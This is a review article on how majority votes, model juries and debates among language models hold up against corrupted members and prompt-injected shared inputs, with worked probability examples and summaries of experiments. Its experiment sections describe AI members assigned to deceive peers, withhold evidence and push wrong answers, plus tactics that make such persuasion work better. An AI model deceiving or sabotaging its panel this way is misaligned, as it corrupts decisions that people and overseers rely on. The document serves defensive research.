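# How well votes, juries and debates among language models withstand attacks and corrupted members

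## How votes, juries and debates among language models work, and how they can be attacked

Language models sometimes give wrong answers, so developers often put a question to several models, or several times to one model, and combine the outputs into a single decision. Such a group is called a panel. If one member errs, the others are supposed to outvote it or persuade it to change its answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) lists fact checking, code review and grading other models' answers among the growing uses of panels.

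That reasoning applies to honest mistakes. A panel may also contain a member that tries to cause a wrong decision, or an outsider may plant hostile text in the material that every member reads. How much damage either can do depends first on how the panel reaches its decision.

### Four arrangements

The simplest panel uses a single model. A developer asks it the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates text, and takes the most common answer. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, used a version of this method on fifty olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each and a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts. The model averaged 39.3 problems right over 21 runs. Nitarach attributes part of the shortfall to problems where at least one of the eight attempts was right but a more common wrong answer won the vote.

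A jury consists of different judge models that work separately. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge model as one that takes one or more texts with some instructions and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. In a jury, for example, three models from three developers might each mark an exam answer right or wrong, and the majority mark would stand. Some juries use a stricter rule, such as those in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which accept a piece of database code only when every judge agrees.

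In a debate among equals, the members see each other's answers before giving their final ones. For example, three copies of a chatbot might each work out a sum, read each other's working, and answer again. The majority's final answer becomes the group's answer.

In the last arrangement, a judge who takes no part in the debate decides its outcome. For example, one model argues that a contract permits subletting, another argues that it does not, and the judge rules on the question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of debate, with a human judge, in 2018 as a check on powerful AI systems. Many later experiments used a language model as the judge instead.

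Real systems often combine these methods. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most debating groups end with a majority vote, a judge's ruling or a consensus, meaning that nobody objects, and that papers are sometimes unclear about whether they mean a majority vote or a consensus. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker, because a lone dissenter can block a consensus indefinitely but would lose a majority vote.

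### The jury proposal

By early 2024, the common way to grade a model's free-form answers was to ask one large model, usually GPT-4. The claim that several small judges from different model families can replace that large judge, and grade better and more cheaply, comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). A family is the set of models that one developer builds on a shared base or training lineage. The jury had three members: Command R from Cohere (where the researchers worked), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. The researchers compared the jury with GPT-4 on six datasets, using human judgement as the standard. The datasets covered questions that one look-up can answer, questions that need several, and head-to-head comparisons of chatbot replies. They combined the judges' verdicts by vote when answers were either right or wrong,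 and by averaging when judges gave scores from one to five.

For the first sort of question, agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which equals 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The jury scored 0.763 on Natural Questions, against 0.627 for GPT-4. It also scored higher than GPT-4 on TriviaQA (0.906 against 0.841) and HotpotQA (0.867 against 0.830). The jury's ranking of chatbots was closer to the public's (a correlation of 0.917, against 0.817), and the whole jury cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4. Mixing model families was also meant to counter judges' tendency to favour their own outputs. On one of the datasets, each judge's own model received its most inflated score from that judge, and pooling reduced this bias.

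It is less clear how much of the gain came from pooling. Haiku alone scored 0.749 on Natural Questions, so most of the jury's lead over GPT-4 there comes from having better judges for the task rather than from combining their votes. On HotpotQA, Haiku alone scored 0.873 and beat the jury it belonged to. GPT-4 also did poorly partly because of its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Verga and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few juries and no mathematics or reasoning tasks, and they leave open how to choose a jury's members.

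They also did not test attacks. The answers came from ordinary models doing ordinary tasks, and none of the three judges was corrupted. The comparison therefore gives no evidence on whether a jury that grades honest answers better than GPT-4 does is easier or harder to fool.

### The debate protocol

Most experiments on debate among equals derive from the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of one model, usually three, first answer the question alone. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning, with a request to use them as additional information and give an updated answer. This step can be repeated, and two rounds were the norm.

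In one example, two copies of a model were asked how many gems were in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy made an algebra mistake and answered 225. The second found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After reading this, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but got the number of emeralds wrong and answered 560. It accepted 595 after one more exchange. The second copy kept its answer throughout.

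In a test with three copies of GPT-3.5 and a hundred problems per task, debate reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote. On school mathematics, debate reached 85.0%, a single copy 77.0% and a majority vote 81.0%, but debate's lead over voting was within the reported error. Debate sometimes reached the right answer even when every copy started with a wrong one, which a vote on the first answers could not do.

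Du and colleagues describe the copies as converging on a common answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalizes the protocol and ends it with a majority vote over the last round's answers, so a plain vote is a debate with no rounds. On this comparison, the rounds added little. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 72.1% for a single copy, 76.9% for the vote and 73.8% for the best form of debate. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The two papers used different models and different numbers of copies, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the larger comparison, in *Debate or Vote*, gives no reason to assume that debate improves on a vote, even when every copy is honest.

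Du and colleagues also noticed that their models were "agreeable", which matters when a member of the debate is corrupted. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates settled on a wrong answer, which every copy of the model then confidently affirmed.

### Two kinds of attack

The first kind of attack puts a corrupted member on the panel, which may be a model that somebody has tampered with or one whose instructions an attacker has set. The attacker controls the vote of one member, sometimes more, and everything a corrupted member writes to the others in a debate. The attacker does not control the other members or the counting. The attacker knows what any member knows, which is the question and, once a debate is under way, the others' answers. In a harsher version, the attacker also knows the correct answer and can pick the wrong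 one that looks most plausible. The attack succeeds only if the panel as a whole makes a wrong decision, or if a panel that needs agreement cannot decide.

How much influence one corrupted judge has depends on the voting rule. If a jury must be unanimous to accept an answer, that judge can block every good answer, but it can't get a bad one accepted unless all the honest judges also err. Under majority rule, it can help block good answers or accept bad ones, but its vote changes the result only when the honest judges are closely split.

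The second kind is the shared-input attack, in which an attacker who is not a member controls some of the text or images that every member reads, such as a sentence in a document under review or a passage in the answer that a jury is grading. The hostile text may be a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the material which a model then follows. Al Masoud and colleagues' review lists an attack of this type that makes a judge model select whichever response the attacker has chosen. The hostile text may instead be a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

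Attackers' knowledge varies more with a panel than with a single model. An attacker may know the inner workings of one panel member, may only be able to send it queries and read the replies, or may not know which models are on the panel. In the last case, the attacker must build the attack on some other model and rely on transfer, which means that the text also works against models it was not made for. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. For a panel, success has to be judged by the combined decision, so an injection that captures two judges out of five but doesn't change the jury's verdict counts as a failure.

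### Condorcet's theorem and five voters

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter must be better than chance, which in the simplest version means that all voters have the same probability of being right, greater than one half. The voters must also be independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the odds that another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most land on the correct side.

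If five voters are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 94% of the time. The majority is right when at least three voters are. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 0.205, because there are ten ways to pick the three. The probability is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.410, for exactly four and 0.8⁵, or 0.328, for all five. Before rounding, the three probabilities add up to 0.942.

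Now let some of the five always vote for the wrong option while the rest carry on as before.

| Members that always vote wrong | Honest members | Correct votes needed from the honest members | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | at least 3 | 94% |
| 1 | 4 | at least 3 | 82% |
| 2 | 3 | all 3 | 51% |
| 3 | 2 | out of reach | 0% |

A single corrupted member removes nearly all the benefit of voting, since the panel is then right 82% of the time, hardly more often than one honest model alone. With two corrupted members, the panel does little better than a coin flip. Voting still helps a developer who cannot tell which member is corrupted, because picking one of the five at random would give a right answer only 64% of the time with one corrupted member and 48% with two.

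Adding members helps as long as the corrupted share stays small. If each honest member is right 80% of the time, a large panel tends towards the right answer only if 0.8 times the honest share of the panel exceeds one half, which means that less than 37.5% of the panel can be corrupted. A panel of fifteen with three corrupted members is right 93% of the time. With six corrupted members it is right only 44% of the time, which is worse than a panel of five with the same proportion corrupted.

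A vote also tolerates more error when there are more than two options, because honest members' mistakes are spread over several wrong answers. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote can then succeed even if each member is right less than half the time, provided the correct answer is still the most likely one. Corrupted members who all choose the same wrong answer reduce this advantage.

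### Why discussion changes the sums

All of this assumes that the honest members keep voting as they would have voted alone. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states that the independence condition requires voters not to be influenced by each other or by any external factor. A debate breaks the first part of this condition by design, since its members are meant to influence each other.

An old model from the jury literature gives a sense of how much damage a corrupted member can do by persuading others. In the model, each voter copies the judgement of one opinion leader with some probability. Suppose the leader is the corrupted member of the panel of five, and each honest member copies it a quarter of the time and otherwise votes independently, with 80% accuracy as before. Each honest member is then right 60% of the time. The panel needs at least three of its four honest members to be right, which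 has a 48% chance of happening, compared with 82% in the table for a corrupted member that votes without influencing the others. Fairly modest persuasion therefore does more damage than corrupting a second member. The one-quarter copying rate is only an illustrative assumption, and experiments are needed to measure how often members are persuaded during debate.

Discussion could also help the panel if honest members explain the error to those who have made it, but the analysis by Choi and colleagues gives no reason to count on this. In their model, each member holds a degree of belief in every possible answer and adds to it each time another member names that answer. Under this rule, a member's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next (a martingale, in probability theory). Individual debates drift towards the truth or away from it, but the drift cancels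 out on average. This result assumes that members' answers reflect their own beliefs. If one member repeats the same wrong answer in every round, the rule moves everybody else steadily towards it, and more rounds move them further. Real models can also weigh the reasons they read, which the rule leaves out, so the analysis is only a warning.

### Why shared text threatens independence

Secret ballots would stop members from persuading each other, but they would not make the votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes may have no effect on one another and still go wrong together, because something else affects them all. For example, jurors who never speak to each other can still all be misled by the same witness.

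Language models tend to make some of the same errors even when no one is attacking them, which can greatly reduce the benefit of voting. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats full independence as unattainable for models with overlapping training data. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers, all built on one underlying model, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best of the three. Using judges from different model families does not solve this by itself. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated that nine judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones.

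A shared-input attack exploits this problem. Suppose that a hostile text fools each member of a panel 30% of the time. If the members fall for it independently, it fools a majority of five in 16% of attempts and a majority of fifteen in 5%. If they all fall for the same texts, it fools the panel in 30% of attempts at any size, so extra members add no protection. Each member's individual score is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell which kind of panel it has by testing members one at a time.

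Dietrich and List (2004) worked out the general form of this limit for human juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their model, jurors respond to the facts of the case only through a shared body of evidence. Someone who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors in a row vote to acquit should expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence appears to be misleading. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, without exceeding it.

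Hostile text fits this model imperfectly. Dietrich and List call evidence misleading when it would deceive even an ideal observer, but an ideal observer would not obey an instruction buried in the document it was grading. Injections work because actual language models share a weakness. A later theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey covers that case better because it lets the voters' competence vary with the circumstances. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of circumstances in which a member is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which a member is equally likely to be right or wrong.

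An attacker tries to create conditions in which majority voting does not improve accuracy. A text that fools each member 60% of the time breaks Condorcet's condition that voters be right more often than chance. Even if the members err independently, that text fools the majority of a five-member panel 68% of the time, and the rate rises with larger panels.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* contains a proof that a majority vote keeps the correct verdict under every permitted alteration of the input if more than half the members each do so on their own. The proof does not require the members to be independent. Whether a panel of models from different families meets this condition depends on transfer, which is how often a text that defeats one member also defeats most of the others.

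## One persuasive member in a debate among equals

In a debate, every honest member that a corrupted member persuades adds another vote for the wrong answer. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of how much damage this does.

### Three members, one with a wrong answer to defend

The test followed the debate procedure of Du and colleagues. Three copies of one model answered multiple-choice questions in three rounds, with discussion before the second and third, and a majority vote at the end decided the answer.

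The researchers corrupted one of the three copies by assigning it a wrong option and telling it to convince the others. They reminded it of this option after each round so that it would not change its answer. The two honest copies were not told that anyone was trying to mislead them.

The questions came from four sets: MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects; TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; and Scalr, on cases before the US Supreme Court. The researchers drew a hundred questions from each and ran them five times. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and three smaller open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B.

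In one debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 discussed why programs written in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflows, a kind of memory error. The two honest copies correctly answered that the languages' ready-made functions do not check the length of text. The corrupted copy defended an option about checks on external memory. After one exchange, one honest copy switched to that option because it seemed more "encompassing". The other kept the right answer, but it now faced two opponents instead of one and switched in the last round.

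The table shows changes from the first round to the third, in percentage points. Each range covers the four question sets. The last column is the change in how often an honest member gave the same answer as the corrupted one.

| Model used for all three members | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the honest members | Agreement with the corrupted member |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −20 to −30 | −21 to −28 | +28 to +40 |
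| Llama 3 8B | −12 to −25 | −15 to −27 | +33 to +43 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9 to −23 | −10 to −20 | +18 to +30 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −9 to −17 | −8 to −16 | +10 to +23 |
| GPT-4o | −6 to +9 | −7 to +5 | −10 to −5 |

With four of the five models, the honest members became less accurate on every question set and moved towards the corrupted member's answer. But the honest copies of GPT-4o moved away from the corrupted copy's answer on all four sets, and on two of them the majority was more accurate after the debate than before it.

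### The vote it casts and the votes it wins

These changes understate the damage, because the corrupted member had already voted in the first round. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate the theoretical effect of that vote. In a panel of three whose honest members are independent and right 80% of the time, corrupting one member lowers the majority's accuracy by 25.6 points, from 89.6% to 64%, before any debate begins.

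The round-by-round results give estimates of the harm done by the corrupted copy's vote and by its influence in discussion. On TruthfulQA, an honest copy of GPT-3.5 was right 55.5% of the time in the first round, while the majority was right 47.2% of the time. After two exchanges, the honest copies were right only 28.3% of the time and the majority 21.6%. The honest copies' accuracy does not include the corrupted vote, so their 27-point loss came from the discussion. Over the same rounds, their agreement with the corrupted copy rose from 23% to 63%, which suggests that they were mostly adopting its answer rather than changing answers at random.

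Across all five models and four question sets, the first-round majority was 4 to 13 points less accurate than a single honest member. This gap understates the harm from the corrupted vote, since three honest members would usually have done better than one. By this measure, the discussion did more harm than the vote with GPT-3.5 on every question set.

The vote lowered accuracy less than the theory predicts. Two independent members who are each right 55.5% of the time would both be right on only 31% of questions, yet the GPT-3.5 panel began at 47%, most likely because copies of one model tend to get the same questions right. The published agreement scores imply that the two honest copies gave the same answer to about 72% of the TruthfulQA questions, whereas independent copies would have agreed on about half at most. This similarity helped the honest members outvote a lone opponent, although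 similarity between members usually weakens a panel.

With GPT-4o, the corrupted copy's vote did more harm than its persuasion. On the Supreme Court questions, the first-round majority was 12 points less accurate than a single honest copy, and the debate then recovered 9 of those points. However, GPT-4o was also poor at sabotage. On MMLU, the corrupted copy answered 33% of the questions correctly in the first round, despite its instructions, and 16% in the last. Because the honest and corrupted members were always copies of the same model, the experiment cannot show whether the honest copies were hard to persuade or the corrupted copy was unpersuasive.

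### Why discussion removes the protection of a silent vote

When three members vote without discussion, a lone corrupted member wins only if an honest member makes a mistake independently. In a debate, the corrupted member can cause that mistake, and persuading one honest member is enough for a majority. That member then also argues for the wrong answer, as happened in the debate about buffer overflows.

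Choi and colleagues' model of debate lets us calculate this effect. Each member has a weight for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's weight divided by the sum of the member's weights, and it gives the answer with that probability. After each round, the member adds 1 to an answer's weight for each member, including itself, that gave that answer.

When every member is honest, a member's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same. Suppose its weights add up to S and its belief in the correct answer is p, so the weight on that answer is pS. It then counts n answers, each with probability p of being correct. On average, this adds np to the weight of the correct answer and n to the total. Its expected new belief is (pS + np) / (S + n), which equals p.

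The paper states that its result requires the average belief of the members being counted to equal the member's own. This holds if the members all start alike and all read each other. A member that always gives the same wrong answer breaks the condition, because it adds to the total in every round but never to the count for the correct answer.

The numbers in this example are not from the paper. Two honest members debate a third that is always wrong. Each honest member starts with a belief of 0.8 in the correct answer, which is a weight of 1.6 out of a total of 2. In the first exchange, it adds an average of 1.6 to the correct answer's weight and 3 to the total, so its expected belief falls to 3.2 / 5, or 0.64.

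| Exchanges so far | Honest member's expected belief in the correct answer | Chance that both honest members, and so the panel, are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 28% |

A panel of three honest members would have been right 89.6% of the time. In this example, the corrupted vote lowers that by about 26 points, and three exchanges lower it by another 36. Under the paper's rule, a member counts its own last answer as well as those of its two peers. If honest members counted only their peers, the fall would be faster, with beliefs of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.44 after the first, second and third exchanges.

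How far belief falls depends heavily on the starting weight, meaning how firmly a member holds its first opinion. With a starting weight of 20 instead of 2, expected belief would still be 0.71 after three exchanges. Adding honest members also slows the decline, though neither change stops it. In a panel of six with one corrupted member and a starting weight of 2, expected belief is 0.62 after three exchanges.

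Real models do not follow this pattern exactly. In the illustration, each exchange does less harm than the one before, because the honest members' weights accumulate and new answers count for less. The honest copies of GPT-3.5 showed no such slowdown, losing 14 points in the first exchange and 13 in the second on TruthfulQA, and 9 and then 19 on MMLU. The rule ignores arguments, so it cannot represent a member that finds a wrong explanation convincing.

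### More members, more rounds and better arguments

Amayuelas and colleagues varied the size of the panel on TruthfulQA from two to six members, always with one corrupted. With two members, accuracy was close to zero, since a single honest member cannot form a majority. Accuracy was higher with more honest members, but it still fell from round to round, by a similar proportion at each panel size. This fits the arithmetic of the previous section, in which adding honest members reduces the corrupted member's influence but does not eliminate it.

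Longer debates did not help. The researchers let panels of three debate for up to nine rounds to see whether the honest members would use their own knowledge to recover, but once those members had switched to the wrong answer, they stayed with it. Adding rounds may therefore just give the corrupted member more time to persuade the others.

The researchers also gave the corrupted member more resources. In one version, a separate model chose the most convincing of several arguments that the corrupted member had written. With GPT-3.5, the panel's loss during the debate on TruthfulQA grew from 25.6 to 32.4 points. With GPT-4o, a gain of 2.6 points became a loss of 5.0. In another version, the corrupted member received background text about the question. This helped it slightly with GPT-4o but not with GPT-3.5, where the panel lost 23.3 points, slightly less than the original 25.6. These effects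 are modest and were measured on a hundred questions, but the first version shows that GPT-4o's apparent immunity depended partly on how well the corrupted member argued. None of the corrupted members had special training in persuasion.

The simplest defence is to warn the honest members that some participants might be trying to mislead them. This warning usually improved accuracy on TruthfulQA and reduced agreement with the corrupted member. It failed with some models, however, and the researchers judged it insufficient by itself.

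Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) later studied the same kind of attack in *When collaboration fails*, published in *Scientific Reports*. Their single corrupted member relied on coherent, confident and misleading arguments instead of technical tricks. It lowered the panel's accuracy by 10% to 40%, almost the same range that Amayuelas and colleagues had reported for the panel's total loss (10% to nearly 40%). It also raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Larger panels, longer debates and simple warnings did not reliably help.

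In the 2024 experiment, extra text made little difference to the attack, but Kraidia and colleagues found that retrieved documents can strengthen a corrupted member. Even poor documents can do this, because they make a flawed argument look more credible, so citations in a debate are not a reliable sign of honesty. If this finding holds generally, giving every member a search tool could help an attacker as well as the honest members.

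### A misleading adviser on engineering problems

*Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion without a vote. A leader model did a calculation while an adviser tried to mislead it. The leader made the decision, so the adviser could succeed only by changing the leader's answer. This is not a debate among equals, but it isolates persuasion, which caused most of the damage to the GPT-3.5 panels.

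The main task was to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe. The correct answer is 0.32 pascals, but the adviser defended a wrong friction formula that gives 0.125 pascals. Both models were GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. The researchers ran each version of the test at least thirty times.

The leader's instructions strongly affected how often it rejected the wrong answer. Without any warning, it accepted the wrong answer every time. The standard instructions told it to beware of misleading advice, and it then rejected the wrong answer in 47% of runs. Telling it that the adviser had been wrong in the past raised the figure to 63%, while describing the adviser as imprecise lowered it to about 30%. Leaders that were not told to be brief rejected the wrong answer in up to 87% of runs. The researchers suspect that a leader that writes more is more likely to work out the problem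 before considering the advice.

This result is more favourable to warnings than the 2024 experiment, but the two are compatible, since in both cases warnings helped but left a large part of the problem in place. In the engineering tests, warnings also did harm when all the advisers were honest. A leader warned to expect a saboteur kept looking for one, and more of its discussions ended without a decision. These panels did worse than some that contained a misleading adviser.

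The leader was more likely to accept errors that looked plausible. For a loaded beam, it accepted fewer than 10% of wrong answers that assumed an obviously wrong cross-section, but significantly more when the adviser used the right shape with its axes swapped. In basic mathematics, a wrong result that could pass for a rounding difference fooled the leader half the time, compared with less than 15% for errors in addition, matrix multiplication and eigenvectors. A small rounding error is often harmless, so that result matters less than the one for the beam. Experiments that assign a random wrong option may therefore underestimate how often an attacker would succeed by choosing the most believable one.

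The order of speaking also had a large effect. With one honest and one misleading adviser, the leader was never misled when the honest adviser spoke first, but was misled in 30% of runs when the misleading adviser spoke first. (Elsewhere the paper gives this second figure as 46.7%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.) Wiesmeier and colleagues compare this to anchoring, the human tendency to stay close to the first figure heard. In the debates described earlier, all members write their first answers at the same time, so the first round is protected from this effect.

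On the pipe problem, two more capable leaders, GPT-4o and o3-mini (an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering), never adopted the attacker's wrong answer. With so few runs, however, the true rate could be as high as 12%. GPT-4o still gave the correct answer only 62% of the time, so a test that records only whether the attacker's answer won would miss the runs in which the leader resisted the attacker but failed to answer correctly.

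The o3-mini result fits broader findings in *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025). The paper reports that models which reason before answering hold on to their initial beliefs more firmly when others try to persuade them, and that they become much more persuasive when the others can read their reasoning. The members of a panel of reasoning models may therefore be harder to persuade, but a corrupted member may also be more persuasive.

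### When each member holds different evidence

So far every honest member could have solved the problem alone, which gave it some basis for resisting. In many real tasks, members know different things and have to rely on each other's reports. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tested this with 120 short stories in which people move an object from place to place. Five copies of one model each saw only part of the story and had to work out together where the object ended up. Their combined observations were always enough to determine the answer.

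The researchers ran each story twice, once with five honest members and once with one member corrupted. The corrupted member had seen the object's last move, so it knew the right answer, and it tried to stop the group from finding it. The members first voted based on what they had seen, then exchanged reports and voted again, and finally held three rounds of discussion. The group succeeded if at least three of the four members other than the corrupted one named the true location.

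When every member was honest, the groups succeeded in 72.5% of 360 runs across GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. With a corrupted member, they succeeded in 14.2%. About half of the 309 failures with a corrupted member ended with a majority for the false location, and about half ended with no agreement. The weakness is therefore not confined to the small models of 2024, though the researchers set these models to reason little or not at all, which may have made them easier to mislead.

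Part of this fall would have happened even if nobody had believed the lie, because the corrupted member was a key witness and by lying it also withheld what it had seen. The share of votes for the false location is a better measure of deception. It rose by 44.0 points for GPT-5.5, 44.4 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 37.9 for Grok-4.5. Grok-4.5 did best of the three when every member was honest and worst when one was corrupted, so being good at combining honest reports evidently did not make it good at checking them. Its success rate fell by 79 points, partly because its members often answered that they did not know.

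Yan and colleagues also traced how the false report spread. Most of the gap between honest and corrupted groups appeared as soon as members had read each other's reports, before the open discussion began. Members adopted the false report more readily than the matching true report in the honest runs. They then repeated it to each other, and kept doing so after the corrupted member had left. Removing a saboteur halfway through may therefore achieve little unless the group also discards any conclusions other members have based on its claims.

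Adding observers who had seen nothing made groups less likely to agree on the false location, but no more likely to find the true one. This still helps in a system where a wrong decision is worse than no decision.

Voting without discussion does not solve the problem here. In the first vote, before any exchange, no group had a majority for the truth, and more than three quarters of the votes were for "unknown". On a multiple-choice question, a developer who fears a corrupted member can skip the discussion and count the first answers. But when the evidence is split among the members, they have to share it, and the group needs some way to judge what they report.

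### Honest members who abandon correct answers

Members of a debate sometimes give up correct answers even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared the majority's answer before and after debate in ten panels of three honest members. Some panels were copies of one model, and others combined GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten panels, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU it lowered accuracy in seven panels, and accuracy in the worst affected fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On school mathematics it raised accuracy in six.

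Several of these differences are smaller than the margin of error. With three copies of GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models, the score changed by less than a point on every set. The larger losses occurred in panels with weaker members. Wynn and colleagues found that models often moved from correct to incorrect answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and they conclude that the models tend to agree rather than challenge a flawed argument.

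Experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest the same, although they present their results as evidence that accuracy stays level during debate. They averaged the accuracy of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B in each round. The averages were fairly flat on most question sets, but on formal logic they fell from 49.4% in the first round of debate to 40.5% in the fifth. The first exchange may also have lowered accuracy, which a comparison between debate rounds would not show. On arithmetic, a single copy working alone scored 81.4%, while the five copies averaged 54.0% in the first round of debate.

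They also ran a version of the debate that would be impossible in practice, in which any member that gave the correct answer kept it from then on. After five rounds, average accuracy over the seven question sets was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in an ordinary debate. The gap roughly shows how many correct answers are lost during an ordinary debate, but it overestimates the loss because the rule also preserves lucky guesses, which are common on multiple-choice questions.

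Given these losses, some of the decline that Amayuelas and colleagues measured between rounds might have occurred even among three honest copies. That effect is unlikely to explain most of the decline for GPT-3.5. Its honest members lost 21 to 28 points on every question set, more than any honest panel's majority lost in the later study, and they moved towards the answer that the corrupted member was defending.

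Researchers have offered different explanations of why honest members give way. One is conformity, where a member changes its answer because others disagree, whatever their reasons. The engineering tests provide some support for this, since the leader was misled less often when its prompt contained only the physics question and did not mention working in a team. The model by Choi and colleagues is a pure case of conformity, because its members respond only to how many others gave each answer.

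Following the majority cannot be the whole explanation, however. Two honest members who both start with the right answer outnumber the corrupted one, so a member that only followed the majority would keep that answer. In the buffer-overflow debate, conformity could explain why the second honest copy switched, because it was outnumbered by then. But the first copy left a majority of two to join a minority of one, apparently because it found the argument persuasive. Reasoning models also persuade more when others can read their thinking, which suggests that the content of an argument matters.

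A member's influence also depends on which models it is debating. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL and Grok-4.20-Fast debate which diseases were shown in photographs of plants. When Qwen-VL changed its verdict, it credited GPT-4.1's reasoning 882 times and Grok's 324 times. Grok credited GPT-4.1 17 times. Grok changed its verdict least often of the three, in 1.3% of cases, and was among the least accurate. It had not been corrupted, but when a member that rarely changes its verdict and still persuades others is wrong, it has much the same effect as the always-wrong member in the illustration above.

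These counts rely on the reasons the models gave, which may not be the real causes. A cleaner test would show members the same answers with and without the arguments and compare how often they switch. If members switch mostly because of how many others hold an answer, hiding that number should help. If they switch mostly because of the arguments, the obvious remedy is to hide the arguments, but that would leave little reason to hold a debate.

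## A judge who hears one honest and one dishonest debater

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a kind of debate in which only the judge's verdict counts, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by persuading its opponent. The judge knows that one side must be wrong, and each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. A dishonest debater wins only if the judge still prefers its case after hearing the opponent. Irving and his colleagues assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

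### Stories that the judge could not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence for this assumption. For each question about a science-fiction story, the judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. In the main tests, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. They could quote the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

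The study compared debate with two baselines. In the first, the judge saw only the question and the two answers. In the second, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the adviser.

| What the judge had to go on | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
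| One adviser, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposed debaters | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered about three fifths of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. The dishonest debater still won about a quarter of the debates judged by models and an eighth of those judged by people. When people chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

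### Why better arguing helped the truth

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive. A debater wrote up to sixteen versions of each argument, and another model, which like the judge had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This procedure selects arguments for persuasiveness regardless of truth, so it could have helped the dishonest debater just as much as the honest one.

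To find out, the researchers rated each debater with the Elo system used in chess, once for debates in which it defended the correct answer (C) and once for debates in which it defended the wrong one (W). When two copies of the same debater meet, the chance that the honest copy wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((W − C) / 400)).

If the two ratings are equal, the judge has a 50% chance of picking the correct side. A lead of about 200 points for the correct side raises this to 76%, the accuracy of the model judges in the table. The lead was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall, which made judges more accurate.

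With a single adviser, the same selection made judges less accurate, because it improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. The researchers suggest that training had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. In a debate, an opponent can answer a better-argued falsehood by quoting the story.

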